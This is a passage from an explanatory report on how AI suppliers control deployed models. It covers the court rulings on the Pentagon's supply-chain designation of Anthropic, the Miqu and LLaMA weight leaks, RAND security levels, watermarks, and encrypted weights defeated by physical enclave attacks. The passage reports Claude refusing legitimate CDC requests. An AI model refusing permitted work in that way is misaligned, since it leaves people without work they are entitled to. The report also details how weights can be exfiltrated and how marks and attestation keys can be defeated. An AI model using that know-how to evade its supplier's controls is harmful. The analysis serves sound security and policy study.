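The statute lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin read this as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and negotiated over them for months. She reasoned that if the Pentagon could call a supplier an adversary for being stubborn or asking awkward questions, the law would not really limit its power.

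The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. She found no concrete reason to expect sabotage, and observed that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The Pentagon decides whether and when to install future versions of Claude.

Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had not explained why a less drastic measure would not work. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic.

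The officials' behaviour also gave her reason to doubt that they feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon may choose another supplier under the ordinary rules, and Amodei had offered several times to help it switch.

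The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted Lin's point that judges may review national security decisions, but argued that a company cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He objected to the terms of the contract, so his argument would stand even if Anthropic had no technical access.

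### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law defines the risk more broadly. It covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. An American company in a dispute with its customer fits this wording more easily than it fits the word "adversary".

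In April the judges had already refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas as saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticised Hegseth's decision.

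On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk to national security.

When the majority summed up its reasons, it relied first on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, and did not cite any ability to reach a deployed model. Anthropic admits that these restrictions stop Claude from doing things the company wants to prevent, and the D.C. Circuit noted that they had blocked requests from government users "on more than one occasion".

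In one such incident in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. According to Lin, Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the CDC suspected malice. The incident is good evidence that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic adapted for government users.

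The majority's other example was the disagreement over the operation abroad. It said this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". An executive's doubts could have affected whether Anthropic complained of a breach of contract or wanted to supply another model, but they could not have changed the answers of a static model already on the network.

The majority also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for supporting regulation of AI. Lin had looked at officials' statements about the company's "arrogance" and reached the opposite conclusion.

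The two rulings therefore do not conflict on the technical question. The judges disagreed about whether a supplier's openly stated restrictions can count as a supply chain risk and about how closely a court should examine the government's reasons.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The group argues that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and creates uncertainty for contractors.

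### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. The company also argued that he had skipped a warning that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it warned that other American firms could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

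In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing that month.

Unless the court changes its decision, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 Act, even though Lin struck down the designation under the other statute.

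### What Anthropic could and could not control

The dispute gives unusually clear answers to the four questions about control.

| Question | Claude Gov on the Pentagon's networks |
|---|---|
| Who can see the use? | The Pentagon, and perhaps the companies that host the model |
| Who can stop it? | The Pentagon, and perhaps those companies |
| Who can change the model? | Anthropic can train a replacement, but the Pentagon decides whether to install it |
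| Who fixed its behaviour in advance? | Anthropic |

Anthropic has no live access to its deployed models, so they don't need a key from the company each time they start, unlike the locked models covered in a later section.

The government itself cut off access to Claude. After Trump's order of 27 February, the office that manages federal employees announced that it had blocked Claude with immediate effect. The leaders of the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block it with firewalls. The Pentagon moved more slowly, and Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to serve it for up to six months.

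#### Refusals and contract terms

Anthropic influences a running copy mainly through training. Kaplan says the company trains Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. It has also trained the model to refuse to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. These refusals, like other behavior built into the model, work even on an isolated network.

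Claude's refusals could cause trouble in an operation. Testers can't try every request a commander might make, so Claude might refuse one that nobody expected it to refuse. But Anthropic couldn't choose when that happened. Because the model is static, the Pentagon can also look for unwanted refusals beforehand, find out which requests cause them and ask for a different version.

Lin found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce through technology. If a military office had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could not have seen the prompts or stopped the answers. It would have had to learn of the breach from someone else and then complain or go to court, as Moonshot would if a company broke its licence.

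Officials argued that these terms gave Anthropic a "veto" over operations. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. The objection has some force, because a commander who took the contract seriously might lose time waiting for an answer. But the arrangement would have worked only if the Pentagon chose to call, because Claude would have run the same way whether or not anybody asked permission.

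Training and contract terms can overlap. A model trained to respect privacy might refuse a surveillance task that the contract allowed, or carry out a prohibited one if the request looked harmless. Neither removing the clause from the contract nor keeping it would therefore guarantee how Claude responded to the Pentagon's requests.

An operator of gpt-oss can remove its refusals, but a customer of a closed model usually has to ask the developer to change them, as the CDC's experience suggests. Anthropic therefore has more lasting influence over Claude's behaviour than OpenAI has over a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, even though neither company can access the deployed copy.

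#### The next version

Anthropic's strongest remaining power is to decline to supply another model. The Pentagon's existing copy would then gradually become outdated, as Airbnb's copy of Qwen would if Alibaba stopped publishing weights.

The government's actions suggest that it took this power seriously. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. He would not have needed the Act if the Pentagon could have kept the copy it had and lost nothing. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the six-month transition.

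Mythos made continued supply from Anthropic more valuable. Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it briefed senior officials before releasing it outside the company. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model.

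Competition limits this power. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If one of them offers an equally good model, Anthropic loses most of its leverage, much as Moonshot does when a customer can switch to DeepSeek.

Each new version also gives Anthropic a chance to change how Claude behaves, openly or secretly. The Pentagon can protect itself by running the old model while it tests the new one for as long as it likes. But until it finishes, its staff work with an older model while other users, including foreign armed forces, may already have a better one.

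## The leak of Mistral's weights by a customer's employee

A supplier that delivers a closed model to a customer depends on the customer to keep the files private. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers put an unpublished Mistral model on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it.

### How Miqu appeared

On about 28 January a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded files named `miqu-1-70b`, according to VentureBeat. The same day an anonymous user posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. One clue to the model's origin was an instruction on the upload page, *miqu 70b*, to use Mistral's prompt format.

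The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most early tests. On one benchmark it came second only to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Others suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, because it had released Mixtral a month earlier by posting only a BitTorrent link.

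The prompt format was weak evidence, because anyone can train a model to use it. On about 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

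Mensch commented under the files on Hugging Face that the uploader "might consider attribution". He did not demand that the site take them down. He could joke about the leak because the model was old and Mistral had made progress since.

Other users soon changed the model. In the discussion that followed Mensch's comment, *Might consider attribution*, one user pointed out that people had already converted the weights back to 16 bits several times. This doesn't restore the lost precision, but it makes further training easier. *Senku 70B Full 4.0bpw h6 exl2* is a fine-tuned version of one such conversion. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* is a larger, 120-layer model built by stacking three overlapping blocks of Miqu's 80 layers (0–40, 20–60 and 40–80). It was still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

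### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta had lost control of its first LLaMA model in a similar way. According to CyberScoop, it offered the weights in February 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Someone also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

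In June the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how few protections it had. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API or in a restricted environment on its own machines.

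Either alternative would have kept the files with Meta but hindered some research. The senators themselves accepted that having the full model allows work that is harder with a closed one.

### Why a supplier finds out late

Mistral's customer and Meta's researchers received the files legitimately. Software has to read a model's weights to run it in the usual way, and a person who can let a program read a file can usually copy the file too.

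Copying a model's files leaves the originals in place, so the customer's model keeps working and the supplier receives no signal that a copy was made. In both cases the leak became public because someone advertised the files.

A spy or a competitor who stole a model's weights would have no reason to publish them, so the known leaks may be only a fraction of the total. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing LLaMA and Miqu. That count leaves out any theft that nobody noticed.

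Mistral had already given up most of its technical control by delivering the files. After the leak, it also no longer knew who had the model, and people who had never signed a contract with it had copies.

A supplier keeps some control when it doesn't hand over a model's files, as a reported breach in April 2026 shows. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its release, although Anthropic had restricted it to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, thought such a breach was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

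Anthropic's control channel evidently didn't prevent the access or end it immediately, since the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared. But the report was about use of the model, not a copy of its weights. Anthropic or the vendor could close the accounts once it found them, whereas Mistral had no equivalent way to stop people from using Miqu.

### RAND's security levels

A supplier that delivers weights can require the customer to protect them. The two sides can use RAND's framework to discuss how much protection the weights need. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies, and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

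| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who accesses the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct read access to the weights, even for authorised users |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their operations | Limits on outgoing data enforced by hardware |
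| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Complete network isolation for weights not in production use |

A contract that required only RAND's SL2 would not cover a case like Miqu. RAND does not include insiders among the threats SL2 is meant to stop, and warns that they are one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop an employee with legitimate access.

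RAND wrote these measures for AI developers, but it also lists models run by a separate organisation on its own premises as needing protection. If a customer applied SL3, its staff would send text to a reviewed program and get text back, but could not open the weight files. An ordinary vLLM installation would not meet SL3 if its administrators could read the folder that holds the weights.

The customer would also have to keep the weights on dedicated machines and check its employees' backgrounds. Making another full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to make copies. It also recommends training staff to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases that led to convictions for taking data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

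Fine-tuning makes this harder, because the customer then needs more than text from the model. RAND proposes special interfaces for training but warns that they are easy to get wrong. For example, if a function returns even a single weight, an employee can call it repeatedly until they have all of them. Much of the popular software for debugging and studying models gives full access to the weights and so fails the SL3 test.

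A supplier also has to consider its customers together, since a thief can target the least secure copy and even a small risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of copies. If, for illustration, each of 40 customers independently had a 2% chance of leaking the files in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

The supplier can't tell from outside whether a customer follows the rules, so it would need the right to inspect the site. The customer may also resist, because it would pay for much of the security while the supplier would bear much of the loss from a leak. For a few early customers testing an old model, SL3 would probably cost more than it was worth.

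RAND's experts disagreed about some of these measures. Some thought weights can't be secure unless a developer limits access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

### Later standards

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels for protecting the techniques behind a model. These levels are similar to the 2024 levels for weights and build on them without replacing them. The paper also notes that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make the model, so a customer's leak may give competitors some of those techniques as well as a free copy of the model.

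The American standards institute NIST is working on guidance that could apply more directly to customers. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) describes a planned series of security guidelines drawn from NIST's general catalogue of controls. The series will cover model weights, and one guideline is for organisations that adapt and use generative models. In October 2026 the project page still listed only a concept paper and an outline about predictive models, so a supplier writing a contract then would have had to adapt RAND's levels or write its own terms.

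### How long 140 GB takes to leave

The weights of a model like Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. An office connection that can send 100 million bits per second would need

140 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 11,200 seconds,

or a little over three hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower, but an employee could easily start one in the evening and finish before morning. A 4-bit version of 35 GB would take 47 minutes.

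RAND suggests limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Its examples include a server that sends out no more than 400 KB an hour and a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 140 GB | Time for 35 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion bits per second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 million bits per second | 3 hours 7 minutes | 47 minutes |
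| 1 GB a month | 11 years 8 months | 2 years 11 months |
| 400 KB an hour | 40 years | 10 years |

The 35 GB column matters more, because RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight. For a further safety margin, it recommends treating the useful part of a model as a tenth of its size or less. At 400 KB an hour, a thief would need four years to copy a tenth of the 140 GB.

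RAND intended its monthly quota for models of a terabyte or more. The quota protects a 70-billion-weight model less well if several people work together. RAND gives the example of 50 accounts with quotas, and if their users all removed as much as they were allowed, they could take 35 GB in about three weeks. RAND acknowledges that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

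A customer may also need to send out more than 400 KB an hour. An assistant as busy as Airbnb's, with 80,000 exchanges a day, would produce about 80 MB of text daily if each reply took up 1,000 bytes. A limit of 160 MB a day would allow twice that. A thief who used only the spare half would need more than 14 months to send 35 GB, which would give the customer time to notice.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

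A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive. For staff who need unrestricted access to the weights, RAND suggests an isolated room where the computers' USB ports are disabled and nobody may bring storage devices in or out. If the customer enforces the traffic limit in software, an administrator may be able to switch it off, so SL4 puts the limit in hardware.

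### Marks that identify a customer's copy

A supplier can also try to make each copy traceable by giving every customer a slightly different version. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to mark a model, including adjusting how the runtime chooses each token so that the text contains a statistical pattern. This is little use against a leak, because an operator with the files can choose tokens in the normal way.

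A supplier can put more durable marks in the weights themselves. It can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, much as an attacker plants a backdoor. It can then test a suspect model by sending it the prompt, even if someone else is running the model. It can also add a faint pattern of noise to the weights, but it needs the files to check for that pattern.

The arithmetic of a simple noise mark shows why it can survive some damage. Let *wᵢ* be the original weights. The supplier picks *n* of them and gives a customer *wᵢ* + *εsᵢ*, where *ε* is a tiny amount and each *sᵢ* is +1 or −1 in a secret random order unique to that customer. If a copy with weights *w′ᵢ* turns up, the supplier computes

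*S* = Σ *sᵢ*(*w′ᵢ* − *wᵢ*) / (*nε*).

An exact copy of that customer's file scores 1, while another customer's file typically scores within 1/√*n* of 0, or within 0.001 for a million marked weights.

Quantisation changes each weight, often by much more than *ε*. But if the rounding errors are unrelated to the secret pattern, they largely cancel out in the sum. With errors 50 times the size of the mark, the leaked copy's score would typically shift by only about 0.05.

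A deliberate attack is more dangerous. Two customers who compared their files could see which weights differed and scramble them. A thief could also train a new model to imitate the leaked one's answers, a process called distillation. The new model would have its own weights, without the noise.

### Whether marks survive changes to the model

The evidence on real marks is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation which found that the marks a model is trained to put in its text can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging with another model, or pruning (deleting some of the weights). Some marks in the weights have withstood removal much better, but they remain vulnerable to distillation and combinations of attacks. Tse and colleagues likewise warn that an operator can remove a model's built-in labelling by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights.

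Researchers also have no standard test for several changes in a row, such as quantisation followed by fine-tuning. But popular leaked models go through such a series of changes, as Miqu did.

One user in the Hugging Face discussion asked whether the leaker had avoided Mistral's watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had given its partners a quantised version. If so, the watermark only had to be readable in the file Mistral delivered, which is much easier than surviving a change made by the leaker.

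Another method, heritage inference, works without a mark by using statistical tests on the weights to judge whether two models share an ancestor. Comparing two models takes little computation, although merged models are still difficult to test. The method might have linked Miqu to Llama 2 before Mensch did. It would be less help in finding the leaker, because every customer's copy of a model has the same ancestry.

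### What a supplier can do after tracing a leak

Mensch attributed the leak to a customer's employee within about three days. The watermark may have helped, but neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reports how Mistral found the source. Mistral had only a few early customers, so it may not have needed the watermark to identify the source.

A per-customer mark identifies whose copy leaked, but the customer would still have to search its access logs to find the person responsible. That person might be an employee or an outsider who had broken in. A false match could lead a supplier to accuse the wrong customer.

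If the match is right, the supplier can sue, end the contract or withhold its next model. The prospect of being caught may also deter other employees, provided they know about the mark. It evidently doesn't deter everyone, since the person who leaked LLaMA left in a unique identifier meant to track down leakers, according to Analytics India Magazine. Several days later, Meta appeared to have taken no action and the torrent was still available.

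Even a successful lawsuit would leave the copies on other people's computers, and a mark doesn't stop them from running. To prevent a stolen copy from running, the supplier would have to deliver the weights in a form that the customer can use but not read, which requires special hardware.

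## Encrypted weights that a supplier can refuse to unlock

A supplier can deliver a model's files encrypted and keep the key on its own server. The customer's machine has to request the key before it can run the model, and the supplier can refuse. Special hardware lets the machine use the weights without letting the customer read them. An employee like the one who leaked Mistral's model could then copy only the encrypted files, which are useless without the key.

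*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for encrypted weights that a supplier can refuse to unlock. One intended use is putting a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights with the customer. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic said it was still researching and building the technology. Google already offers its closed Gemini models on customers' own servers with similar protection.

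### How the customer's machine gets the key

Encryption can protect a file on a disk, but a processor needs the unencrypted weights to run inference. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for large models, so the machine has to decrypt the weights somewhere. *Confidential computing* confines decryption to a protected part of the hardware, called an enclave. The processor keeps all other software, including the operating system, out of the enclave's memory and turns off debugging tools that could show what happens inside.

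Before delivery, the supplier encrypts the weights *W* with a data key *D*. It then encrypts *D* with a second key, *K*, which never leaves its key server. If Enc(*a*, *b*) means "*a* encrypted with *b*", the customer receives

Enc(*W*, *D*) and Enc(*D*, *K*).

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls a package of encrypted weights "inert" until it reaches the right environment. The customer can store it on an ordinary disk.

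When the customer starts the machine, it loads a program into the enclave. This program contains no secrets, so the supplier can let the customer inspect it. The hardware computes checksums of the program, the operating system and the software that started the machine, and signs them with its own private key. The signed document, called an *attestation*, is evidence of what software the machine is running. The program also generates a temporary pair of public and private keys, and the attestation includes the public key, *p*.

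The program sends the attestation and Enc(*D*, *K*) to the supplier's key server. The server verifies the signature and compares the checksums with those of the software the supplier has approved. If everything matches, it uses *K* to recover *D* and sends back

Enc(*D*, *p*).

Only the program in the enclave has the private key that matches *p*, so a customer who intercepts the message can't use it. The program recovers *D*, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

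The protection also has to cover the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. In one arrangement, the enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for transfer to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory. Intel runs a service that can check the processor's enclave and Nvidia's GPUs together (Intel, 2026).

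The extra encryption takes time, mainly when data move between the processor and the GPU. Nvidia promises security without a loss of performance, but the actual slowdown depends on the model and the workload, so a customer would have to measure it on the machine it planned to buy.

### When the supplier can refuse

The simplest time to refuse is at start-up. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when an approved system needs to decrypt the weights. They also recommend logging every use of the key. The supplier could see from the log when a copy started, but not what its users asked.

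The key server plays no part in inference after start-up. If the supplier withdrew permission, a model already running would keep answering until someone restarted the machine, perhaps months later. The supplier can't make the key itself expire, because a key is just a number.

To stop a running copy, the supplier has to put a time limit in the enclave program. For example, the program could erase the weights unless the key server renewed its permission every day. The customer couldn't remove this rule, because an edited program would have a different checksum and the key server would reject it. The program would also need a clock that the customer couldn't set back.

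The length of the limit is a compromise between stopping misuse quickly and keeping the model available during network failures. A 30-minute limit lets the supplier stop a copy within half an hour, but a four-hour network failure would leave the customer without the model for at least three and a half hours. With a 30-day limit, the customer would hardly notice most failures, but someone misusing the model could continue for up to a month after the supplier found out.

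The supplier can also refuse to unlock the weights when the software changes. Each new version of the enclave program has new checksums, which the supplier must approve before the key server will accept them. The supplier can also withdraw approval from old versions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this essential when an old version has a security flaw, because an attacker could otherwise restart that version and use the flaw to access the weights.

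An operator of gpt-oss can remove its safeguards, but a supplier that delivers encrypted weights can build a filter into the enclave program and release the key only to versions that include it. The customer also can't fine-tune the model unless the supplier provides a way to do so inside the enclave.

Whether the supplier keeps these powers depends on who runs the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places for it: with the cloud company that hosts the model, on a machine belonging to the model's owner, or inside the enclave. A cloud company could in principle use the key to decrypt the weights. A server inside the enclave protects the key best, because the key never leaves the protected memory, and RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this. But the machine then doesn't need to contact the supplier each time it starts, so the arrangement that best protects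 against theft can leave the supplier with less power to stop the model.

### Gemini on a customer's own server

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) is a range of products that run Google's cloud services on customers' premises. One of them, "Gemini on GDC connected API", has a time limit of the kind described above. The customer's machine must stay connected to Google over the internet, and the two exchange a regular signal, or "heartbeat", to confirm the attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the protected virtual machines that hold Gemini shut down until it resumes.

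The documentation describes this as the result of a lost connection and doesn't mention using it as a penalty. But the customer can't complete the exchange without Google, so the model would presumably shut down in the same way if Google stopped answering.

The customer buys the hardware, a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight H200 GPUs. At early 2025 prices, the GPUs alone would cost about $256,000. Gemini runs only on this configuration, and a Google technician must install the software on site. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google then manages the software and the customer maintains the machine. Google Cloud's *Support for Gemini on GDC connected API on Distributed Cloud connected* describes the product as in public preview.

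Google promises that the arrangement keeps all of the customer's data on the premises, but it still receives figures about how the customer uses the model. Google Cloud lists the number of successful requests, the number of different users, input and output tokens, response times, and each GPU's load and temperature. Logging is always on. None of these measurements includes the text of prompts or answers, but they reveal far more about a business than vLLM's optional usage reports do.

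The connection also carries other traffic. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* tells customers to open their firewalls for management, attestation, model downloads and a "recitation check service". Google uses the word "recitation" for answers that repeat existing text. The page doesn't explain what data this check sends. A bank or hospital would want to know whether that data includes any part of an answer.

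The customer must also subscribe to Intel's attestation service and give Google the access keys, and the machine must be able to reach an Intel server. A fault at Intel could therefore interrupt Google's model on the customer's computer.

### Encrypted models behind an air gap

A machine with no network connection can't reach a key server, so either it already holds everything it needs to unlock the model, or someone has to bring it the key. The supplier can set conditions before delivery, such as an end date in the enclave program, but can't change them later. These conditions are therefore built-in influence rather than a control channel.

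Google sells an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud for customers who can't accept a permanent connection. Google Cloud describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025, with confidential computing on both the CPUs and the GPUs. Google has no live connection it could use to stop these copies of Gemini.

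In April 2026 the American company Cirrascale announced a smaller air-gapped version that fits on a single server with eight GPUs. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that the server can be in Cirrascale's data centres or the customer's building. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that Gemini is held only in memory that needs power, so the model is erased as soon as the power goes off.

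Driggers also said that the machine shuts down if anyone violates its protections, and records a mark that stops it from working again. The customer then has to send it back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. This lock works without any contact with Google, but Google can't use it to stop a customer who doesn't violate the protections.

Driggers did not explain how the machine gets the model back after an ordinary power cut. If the machine keeps both an encrypted copy and the means to unlock it, Google has no chance to refuse. If someone has to bring the model or the key, a short power cut could stop the service for days. A buyer would need to know which applies, because it determines how much control Google has.

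Customers receive a new version of Gemini by briefly connecting the machine to Google over a private line. Customers who can never allow a connection get a replacement server, and Cirrascale erases the old one. Google can withhold a new version, as Anthropic could from the Pentagon, but the customer can keep using the version it already has.

| Question | Gemini with a permanent connection to Google | Gemini on Cirrascale's air-gapped server |
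|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use? | The customer. Google receives usage figures | The customer, and perhaps Cirrascale if it hosts the server |
| Who can stop it? | The customer and Google | The customer, and Cirrascale if it hosts the server |
| Who can change the model? | Google | Google, but only through a new connection or a replacement server |
| Who fixed its behaviour in advance? | Google | Google |

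### Physical attacks on protected memory

This scheme works only if the customer cannot read the enclave's memory or forge an attestation. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could do both on common hardware.

The most important attack here is TEE.fail, which a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another term for an enclave. The attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. According to The Hacker News (2025), the parts cost less than $1,000, and the attack works on DDR5, the current type of server memory.

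The recorded data are encrypted, but SC Media explains that Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt memory deterministically, which means the same value in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker can look for repetitions and work out secrets from them. The researchers recovered cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. These sometimes included the keys that sign attestations, taken from machines with every security update installed.

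A stolen attestation key could let an attacker copy a supplier's model weights. The key server can't inspect the customer's machine, so it relies on the attestation's signature. An attacker with the signing key could sign an attestation that describes approved software while running something else, and include their own public key. The server would then send the data key to the attacker, who could decrypt the weights and save them as ordinary files. The researchers showed that stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection, because an attacker can run AI software outside any enclave and still pass the check.

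Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier, both on the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, and used a module that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack succeeded and states that AMD plans no countermeasure, because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either.

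This position is easier to defend in a large cloud data centre, where guards and locked doors keep customers away from the machines. On a customer's premises, the building may belong to the very person the supplier wants to keep from accessing the weights. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, criticises companies of all sizes for exaggerating what enclaves can do. Nvidia, for example, told customers in April 2026 that unauthorised parties, including the infrastructure's operators, could not see or alter protected data.

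Google's connected product uses Intel processors and DDR5 memory, the same general kind of hardware that the researchers attacked. The researchers did not attack Google's product, and it may have other defences. Cirrascale's tamper lock might catch someone who opened the server, but Driggers did not say whether it would detect a device that only monitored the memory.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, points out that an ordinary attestation shows what software a machine is running, but not who has custody of the machine or whether anyone has interfered with it. A supplier can partly make up for this by choosing where the machine is kept. If Cirrascale keeps the server in its own data centre, the customer has no physical access to it, although Cirrascale's staff do.

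Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND had already required protection against physical attacks for enclaves used at its two highest security levels. They also list physical access among the risks in their own design. By RAND's standard, an Intel or AMD enclave in a customer's server room is not enough by itself to protect a model that a hostile state might want to steal.

Encryption is still an obstacle to a less determined thief. Copying an ordinary folder of weights takes one command. The TEE.fail attack requires an expert to open an expensive server and attach home-made electronics, and a customer caught doing this would probably lose its contract. Few people would take the trouble for an old model like the one that leaked from Mistral's customer. But one successful theft is enough to end the supplier's control, because the decrypted copy would keep working even if the supplier turned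 off the key server.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can store the encrypted files and wait for a leaked key or a new way to break the encryption. The supplier can't take back the files, even if it refuses all further requests for the key.

### What the switch costs the customer

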